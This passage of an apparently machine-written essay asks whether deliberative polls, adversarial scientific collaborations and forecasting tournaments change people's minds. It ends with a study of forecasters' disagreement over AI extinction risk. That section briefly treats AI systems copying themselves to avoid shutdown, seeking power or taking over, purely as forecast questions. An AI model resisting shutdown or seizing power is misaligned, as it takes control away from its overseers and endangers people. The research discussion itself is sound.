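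Some of that difference probably existed before the weekend. The participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group, whose share of Republicans was about five percentage points higher. To allow for this, the researchers built a statistical model of how people in the control group intended to vote, given their characteristics in 2019, and applied it to the participants. Its predictions were about right for most of them, but underestimated support for Biden among people whose policy score had been between 3 and 5. The weekend may well have changed some votes, but the raw gap of 24 points overstates how many.

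Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter if changes in opinion fade when the purpose is to consult the public, because the opinion that counts is the one people hold while the arguments are fresh. That seems fair, and a judge in a model debate also needs to be right only when making the decision.

### Recent polls on AI

Several of the latest deliberative polls have been about AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about chatbots, with 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups. For the October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. With only 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points between the two groups' final answers to a yes-or-no question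 could easily be chance.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organise the forum. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. The announcement has no before-and-after percentages, so it is evidence of what participants thought after the discussion, but not of how much the discussion changed their views.

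The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question has an answer that a researcher could mark as correct.

### When the group already agrees

Discussion can also drive people apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to talk about global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants talked only with people from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

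This is group polarization in the strict sense, in which a group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives two causes. The first is that members hear more new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six people who favour a policy meet, each knowing three arguments for it and one against, and no two people know the same argument. Each of them will hear 15 new arguments in favour and only five against, so even someone who weighs every argument fairly will come away more convinced. The second cause is that people compare themselves with those around them and shift their views to stay in good standing.

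A deliberative poll should weaken both causes of group polarization. Random groups contain people from each side, the briefing supplies arguments that nobody in the room would have raised, and participants answer the final questionnaire privately. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the materials they receive. The two camps disagree more about which kind of discussion is typical than about the data.

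Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with Fishkin among them, answered the general claim with data from 21 deliberative polls. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated, for each small group and issue,

*P* = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) × *S*

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the group's average opinion before and after, and *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarized and scores +0.1. One that goes from 0.4 to 0.5 has become more moderate and scores −0.1.

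Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, 45% polarized, and the average score was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. Opinions within the group drew closer together in about 60% of cases, but their standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. Luskin and colleagues also checked whether groups drifted towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members, and found that slightly more than half moved away from those views. The average participant's answer changed by about a fifth of the scale, so these results weren't due to people ignoring the discussion.

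A deliberative poll does not reliably make opinions converge, and it isn't meant to. Fishkin had already made this point in Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* (2009), where he reported no consistent fall in the variance of opinion.

Luskin and colleagues suggest three reasons why other formats give different results. Many formats ask the group to reach a joint decision, which gives people a motive to go along with whichever view is ahead. Many let participants announce their positions during the discussion, for example by a show of hands. And many neither sample people at random nor assign them to groups at random. The Colorado groups clearly differed in this last respect, since each group's members came from one political camp by design. These explanations are plausible but untested, because none of these studies changed one feature of a deliberative poll at a time.

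I would also be careful with the averages, because an average near zero is compatible with strong social pressure in some groups and none in others. Nearly half of the groups did polarize on any given issue. Luskin and colleagues read the lack of a pattern as a sign that people were weighing the arguments on their merits, which is a reasonable inference from indirect evidence.

Some support comes from a different format, town halls whose organisers seated people at tables at random. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* found that participants persuaded one another, but not in the pattern Sunstein's law predicts. Results in the wider literature are mixed, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) relates the differences to who is in the group and the setting in which they talk. A panel of judges for a model debate would also risk polarization if its members leaned the same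 way and talked before voting.

### Reading or talking?

If the briefing papers cause all the opinion change in a deliberative poll, the discussion is an unnecessary expense. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, examined this possibility in an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. A citizens' jury is a small group of people who study an issue and try to agree on recommendations. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that much of deliberation happens in people's heads before they start debating.

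Deliberative polls suggest the opposite. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2010 and 2020, that examined the parts of the process separately. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

These findings may be compatible. While the jurors were learning about the issue, they knew they would soon have to discuss it, unlike people who are only given a briefing paper. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded in 1990 that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements to others. On this reading, discussion matters partly because people expect it. Another possible explanation is that the information phase came first, when attitudes had the most room to change, but evidence from one jury can't settle which is right.

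*Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, by Landemore and Mercier, discusses two opposing objections to deliberation. One is that talking hardly changes minds, and the other, based on group polarization, is that it changes them too much. A similar question arises for debate between AI models. An experimenter who wants to know whether the debate helps a judge should also test a judge who has read a good neutral summary and heard no debate.

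### Better informed, but right?

Deliberative polls measure what people know and what they want. Only the knowledge questions can be marked right or wrong, and the evidence of improvement on them is modest. In the follow-up to America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues asked which party controlled the House of Representatives and which controlled the Senate. Participants did no better on this immediately after the weekend, which had not covered it, but ten months later they had improved relative to the control group. That suggests they were paying more attention to politics, but it doesn't show whether their views on the minimum wage were right.

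The theory behind the method does include something like judge accuracy. Luskin and colleagues define a person's "full-consideration attitude" as the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. An actual attitude is "appropriate" to the extent that it is close to this one, which they express as 1 − |*A* − *A*\*|, where *A* is the actual attitude and *A*\* is the full-consideration attitude. They say that nobody ever knows *A*\*.

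This gap is serious because identical questionnaire answers can reflect either a rise or a fall in appropriateness. Suppose someone moves from 0.8 to 0.6 on a proposal over the weekend. If full consideration would have put them at 0.5, their appropriateness has risen from 0.7 to 0.9, but if it would have put them at 0.9, their appropriateness has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the changes are not just the result of slanted briefings. The Dallas participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and they turned against both Republican positions and a Democratic presidential candidate's proposal. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But a fair process can still reach a wrong answer, particularly if the experts on the panel are wrong.

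Fishkin and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberation as a way of finding out what the public wants, though they note that some theorists defend it as a way of finding the truth. A poll could get closer to testing accuracy if it also asked participants to predict things that would later become known, such as the effect of a new law on employment in their state.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also moderate deliberation. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate for small groups of people in the United Kingdom on subjects such as Brexit, immigration, childcare and the minimum wage. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it.

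In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, each member of a group writes down an opinion. A model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. To train the model, the researchers collected people's reactions over several rounds and used them to build a reward model, which scores a draft by how well the group is likely to receive it. They aimed to maximise the group's approval ratings.

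In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their views afterwards and converged on a shared position. Groups that only exchanged opinions, without the mediator, did not become less divided, so the drafting and criticism seem to have helped.

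*Computation and Deliberation*, a critical essay in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but questions what happens to deliberation when a machine mediates it. The essay argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. With AI mediation, participants do not have to talk to each other, which makes the process easier to run on a large scale but removes the contact that may have warmed the two parties to each other in Dallas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that, despite plenty of speculation, little empirical work has examined how well language models perform such tasks.

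I worry about training for approval because it rewards a statement that everyone likes, whether it is true or false. This may not matter much for childcare policy, where the group mostly needs an acceptable compromise. But with the jar of 430 beans, five people who all overestimate would get a clear, well-drafted statement that it holds more than 500, and all five would endorse it. In a model debate, the debater assigned the other answer would have a reason to bring up Ben's measurement.

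## Do scientific opponents who design a test together come to agree?

Ana and Ben could also settle their argument by opening the jar and counting the beans. Similarly, scientists who disagree can often run an experiment. They first have to agree on which experiment would settle the question and then accept the result, which is often harder.

Kahneman and his wife, Anne Treisman, both psychologists, disagreed about the role of attention in an effect in visual perception that they were studying. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would have a plausible explanation of why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his theory, he explained away the result in the same way. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because each of them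 seemed to become much cleverer when they had an unwelcome result to explain. Neither changed their mind, and they took eight more years to publish a paper on the experiments.

Kahneman's explanation is that people reason forwards before an experiment and backwards after it. Beforehand, they can't see how their own theory could lead to the result their opponent predicts, so they readily concede that such a result would be a problem. Once the result is in, they can much more easily find a small change to the theory that would have produced it, so they can go back on their agreement in good faith.

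### Kahneman's procedure

Kahneman called the usual exchange of critiques and replies "angry science". (He complained that Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, had published a first critique of his work 37 years earlier and still wasn't done with him.) Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published the protocol under which a mediator keeps the records and each side may follow up an inconclusive first study. It also has these rules:

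1. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and explains in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect.
2. The mediator, or arbiter, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
3. Everyone signs a single article. If the two sides still disagree, they write separate discussions, and the arbiter enforces a length limit.

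These rules don't require the participants to agree at the end. Kahneman told the website Big Think that they have to be willing to accept a draw.

Mellers and colleagues thought the method was new until Edwin Locke told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used much the same method in 1988, in a dispute about how people set goals. Mellers's group apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

### The bank teller problem

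The 2001 dispute was about a different puzzle, also about a woman named Linda. This Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Readers of the puzzle must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky thought people make this error because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist.

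Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, suspected that the wording caused the error. "And" can mean "both", but in "we invited friends and colleagues" it covers everyone who is either. Hertwig asked separate groups of students in Munich how many out of 1,000 women like Linda would fit a description, and varied the description between groups. The average answer was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The error disappeared with the clearer wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average was 125.

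Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but did not believe the ambiguity had caused the error. He also thought that "who are" practically tells people to think of a subset. Hertwig then proposed testing a third wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that "and are" would remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Both expected no error with "who are".

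Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description, and in the first experiment also estimated the number of high school teachers. These are the average estimates:

| Description | First experiment (one extra category) | Second experiment (no extra categories) | Third experiment (five extra categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
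| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, Kahneman was right about "and are", but the error also appeared with "who are", which both sides had ruled out. It did not appear with a second character, James, who sounds like an artist and might be a Republican. Hertwig suggested that the extra category was interfering and proposed a second experiment without it, and the results matched his predictions. For the third experiment, Kahneman proposed adding more categories and first having the students rank them, and the error with "and are" came back.

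Nobody had expected this pattern, and the two sides interpreted it differently. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected the idea that ambiguity was to blame. Hertwig agreed that ambiguity mattered less in those two, but thought it explained the second one well and that it was too early to rule it out elsewhere. The second experiment surprised Kahneman, who suggested that people pay more attention to the exact words when they have nothing to compare a category with. This looks like another case of a researcher explaining away an unexpected result, except that he admitted the explanation came after the fact and proposed testing it by repeating the experiment with slightly distracted people. Both agreed that comparing categories makes the error more likely, which had not been part of the original dispute.

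Later evidence favoured Kahneman over Hertwig on the original question. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reported a close replication with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's entry on the 2001 study, the replication found the error again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but it again found no error for James.

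Kahneman took part in three experimental collaborations of this kind, and both sides made wrong predictions in all of them. He came to think this was a good thing, because scientists tend to choose experiments that are likely to support their views, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to prove them wrong.

### Income and happiness

A later collaboration did end in agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a survey with yes-or-no questions about people's feelings on the previous day. They reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth published a study that prompted 33,391 working adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment. He found that average happiness kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling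 of income, well beyond $200,000.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, began by assuming that both findings were sound. Mellers was again the go-between. They guessed that money stops helping an unhappy minority at some point, and looked for this minority in Killingsworth's data. They compared people at the same happiness rank within each income group, such as the person who is happier than only 15% of the group, instead of comparing averages.

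At that position, happiness rose steeply with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all, with the slope falling from 1.90 to 0.34. At the 30% position, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Near the top, at the 85% position, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had anticipated.

An average can hide differences in how income relates to happiness among less happy and happier people. Suppose a certain rise in income is associated with no increase in happiness for the least happy 20% of people, a three-point increase for the next 50%, and a five-point increase for the happiest 30%. The average increase is three points, the same as if everyone's happiness had risen by three.

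Each side could also see how it had gone wrong. Killingsworth had looked only at averages. Kahneman and Deaton had asked questions that people with high incomes answered positively 89% of the time, so their survey could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish degrees of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare it to a memory test that most healthy people pass, which measures dementia but not intelligence.

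This case has limits as evidence. Deaton did not take part and has not endorsed the conclusion. The effect is also small, a difference of only about five points out of 100 in typical happiness between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Killingsworth and colleagues admit they were lucky to find two results that fitted together so neatly. They resolved the dispute without collecting new data, by running an analysis that neither side had thought to run alone. The evidence they used had been available since Killingsworth's first paper.

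### What participants report

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied, including three who had been arbiters. When asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as "complicated".

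A "yes" did not always mean that the respondent had changed their mind. Some said both sides had moved by a similar amount, and others said only their opponent had moved. Five thought their opponent should have moved further. Nobody said the results favoured the other side's view over their own. If two opponents both think the results mostly support them, at least one is wrong, so the 15-point effect Kahneman described probably persists even with careful procedures.

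The more charitable explanation is that the tests usually had no clear winner. The most common outcome was a better understanding of when each side's theory holds. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not warranted it because both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand. One team did find that it disagreed with an existing model partly because of its own choice of analysis.

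Most participants rated the work as better than their other research, and none rated it as worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues knew of one that had broken down, and there may have been others they never heard about. Scientists who suspect that their theory is weak may also avoid taking part. Nobody measured the participants' beliefs before and after, so the figures depend on memory. Tetlock and Clark also advocate the method and worked on one of the projects in the survey. *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that such projects are rare and often indecisive, and that they do not overcome human bias.

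### Two theories of consciousness

The largest test so far concerned what happens in the brain when a person consciously sees something. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain broadcasts the visual information across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the brain.

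*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate consortium. Before the test, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, the criteria for passing and how to interpret possible results. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners in 120 participants, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients.

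| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person is seeing? | Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but gave little or no sign of which way a face was turned | Activity at the back of the brain revealed both, as predicted |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it goes; only the first occurred | Predicted activity lasting as long as the image; this occurred, at a small share of electrodes |
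| Which areas act in step? | Predicted brief coupling with the prefrontal cortex; absent on the main measure, present on a second one | Predicted lasting coupling among areas at the back; any coupling was brief |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory, because the theory holds that this burst updates the contents of consciousness when the image disappears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. A later exploratory search found one that came close, but its bursts were too early. Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the result, since many of the same electrodes responded when the image appeared, and the analysis found the double burst elsewhere in the brain.

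The lack of lasting coupling was the most serious problem for integrated information theory, which holds that the connections within a network specify what a person experiences. The theory did better on the first two questions, but its supporters had agreed that the first was not critical for them. On the second question, only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that tracked how long the image lasted.

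Kahneman predicted that theorists in such projects would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. The record so far is mixed. Leading supporters of both theories signed the paper, which describes the results as a substantial challenge to key claims on each side. But *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

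Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist can give up a claim about which part of the brain is responsible for consciousness and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core, which is difficult to test directly. That may be an evasion or a reasonable revision, and it's hard to tell which until the revised theory makes a prediction of its own. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that other theories of consciousness share some of the predictions, so even a clear pass would not have shown which theory was right.

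### Help from language models

One of the most recent collaborations used AI to prepare the dispute. It concerned "minority salience", the tendency to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. In one earlier experiment, described in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026), 45% of the faces were of Black Americans, but people estimated more than 50% on average. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the minority in the display is also a minority in the viewer's community.

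Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to extract and organise the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and draft possible experiments. The human researchers refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the same group was a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

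That is a better outcome than most participants in Isch and colleagues' survey described, but it doesn't show that the AI was responsible. Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare AI-assisted collaboration with the ordinary kind or with any other way of resolving disputes. The models may have saved time or made the process seem fairer to both camps, but researchers with a clear empirical question and a good experiment might have converged without them. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) replaces the rival theorists with language models, though so far only in a simulation.

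### Data or argument?

In these cases, opponents learned things from new evidence that they had not learned from argument. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about the word "and", but neither had anticipated that "and are" would remove the error only when students had no other categories to judge. The camps in the minority salience dispute had already argued in print, and their confidence converged when they saw the results. In the income case, though, the new evidence came from a new analysis of old data.

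Kahneman's work with Gary Klein is a partial exception. Klein is a psychologist who admires expert intuition, and Kahneman was a critic of it. They ran no experiments, but after six or seven years of discussion they agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, though neither changed his basic outlook. So argument can produce some agreement, at least between patient people who become friends. Nobody has randomly assigned scientific opponents to argue or to experiment, so the comparison depends on a few cases, most of which involve Kahneman or Mellers.

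Evidence that doesn't change the opponents' minds can still be useful to other people. Kahneman's example is behavioural priming, the claim that subtle cues change what people do (for example, that thinking about old age makes them walk more slowly). Other researchers failed to reproduce some of the best-known results. According to Kahneman, the original researchers never conceded, but graduate students now know not to stake a career on the subject. Kahneman retracted a chapter he had written about it, and then noticed that his general view of how the mind works hadn't changed.

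The method depends on having a test whose result both sides can see within a reasonable time. Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, expects it to struggle with moral controversies, in which facts are entangled with values and personal experience. Predictions about the distant future are also difficult, because the decisive observation cannot be made yet. The 2023 project on AI risk had this problem, and its participants could agree only on what to watch for.

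## Why did forecasters stay apart on AI risk after months of argument?

The 2023 project was a second attempt to understand a disagreement from the year before. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

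The second incentive should favour sound arguments over merely persuasive ones, but only on questions that can be scored. The widest disagreement was about outcomes by 2100, which can't be scored yet. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe of any kind, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more pessimistic about other threats, but by much less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

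Critics blamed how the tournament was run. One participant said discussion within the teams had tailed off, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote about the Rootclaim debate, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. If so, more time with better advocates should have helped.

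### Eight weeks on one question

The 2023 project, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025, provided both. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. They also looked for AI safety researchers and generalists who would probably say more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. They chose the two groups to be far apart, so the groups don't represent superforecasters or AI researchers in general.

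The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

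Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

Even this slight convergence was only partly due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The project had no control group that followed the news without talking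 to the other side, so the effect of the arguments alone is unknown.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement: the participants had not engaged with or understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer term, or they differed in ways that went beyond AI.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' main points were that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for expecting extinction is mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed the same points to them. The sceptics correctly reported that the other side was worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and competition that discourages caution.

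A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is important because the sceptics' own main argument applies the same reasoning to catastrophe.

Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants thought the other side still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because being able to list someone's arguments is a fairly low bar for understanding them, and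 the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. But misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do in the next few years, they should have been able to name events that would bring their views closer. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and forecasters spent about an hour on each of four questions.

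For each question, a participant gave the chance *c* that the event would happen and the chance *u*₁ of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers already had the participant's overall estimate, *u*, so they could work out *u*₀, the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, from

*u* = *c* × *u*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *u*₀

A crux is valuable to one person if learning the answer would remove a lot of their uncertainty about the catastrophe. The standard measure of uncertainty is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a crux is the expected fall in this quantity:

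value = *H*(*u*) − [*c* × *H*(*u*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*u*₀)]

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, their estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty, which is similar to the result for the concerned group's best questions. A logarithmic scale is useful here because it gives more weight to a change from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 18%, which makes sense when half the participants put the risk below 1%.

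A second score measures how much a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. The strongest crux was whether METR would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair with the median score were people whom the study calls Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of the METR finding | Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | Estimate if METR finds it | Estimate if it does not |
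|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

To calculate the expected gap, the researchers combined the two people's odds of the finding using the geometric mean, which gives a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. The study reports a slightly larger reduction of 1.22 points because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points.

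If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. The gap will narrow only if METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The calculation also shows why good cruxes are so hard to find. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction on average. If they did, they would have changed their estimates already. If the METR finding has the 31.5% chance Yael gives it, Yael's expected future estimate is still 22.9%. The expected gap falls only because the calculation uses 22% instead. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap could not have fallen below 22.7 percentage points, however they planned to interpret the finding.

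A good crux is a question whose answer both people think is decisive but predict differently. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Once they know whether the growth happened, they will nearly agree. Nobody in the project found a question like this.

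### What they would and wouldn't learn by 2030

The two groups' most informative questions were mostly about different things. The concerned group gave weight to questions about progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), war between major powers, and METR's findings. The sceptics gave more weight to questions about technologies that could kill everyone and AI systems that seek power. Some popular questions, such as whether US growth would average 4% a year, had no value for the median member of either group.

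Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI to at least 5%, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve theirs. The answer to the second question would be expected to move the groups further apart, because the median sceptic would ignore it. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not be a reason to change one's own.

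The cruxes performed poorly partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that event alone would contribute more than 0.1%. The time frame also limited the cruxes, since 2030 leaves 70 more years for something to go wrong. Nobody forecast what they would think if several cruxes went the same way, which might close much more of the gap than any single one.

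The forecasts were also unstable. In the ten-minute version of one question, the median concerned participant said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, lower than their estimate without any incidents. The concerned participants had mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but policy news then led several of them to change their forecasts. It would be unwise to rely on anyone's prediction of how they will react in 2030.

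### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups agreed on more when the question covered a longer period. They expected AI to surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave fairly similar odds that AI would eventually do something terrible, meaning extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10:

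| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' rows don't add up to 30% because each is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in putting powerful systems to use. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

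The groups still disagree, and part of the similarity comes from adding outcomes that they rate very differently. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptical group's was 0.02%. They also disagreed about less complete catastrophes, so the dispute is not just about whether a few people would survive. For AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median was 1%.

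### Two ways to multiply

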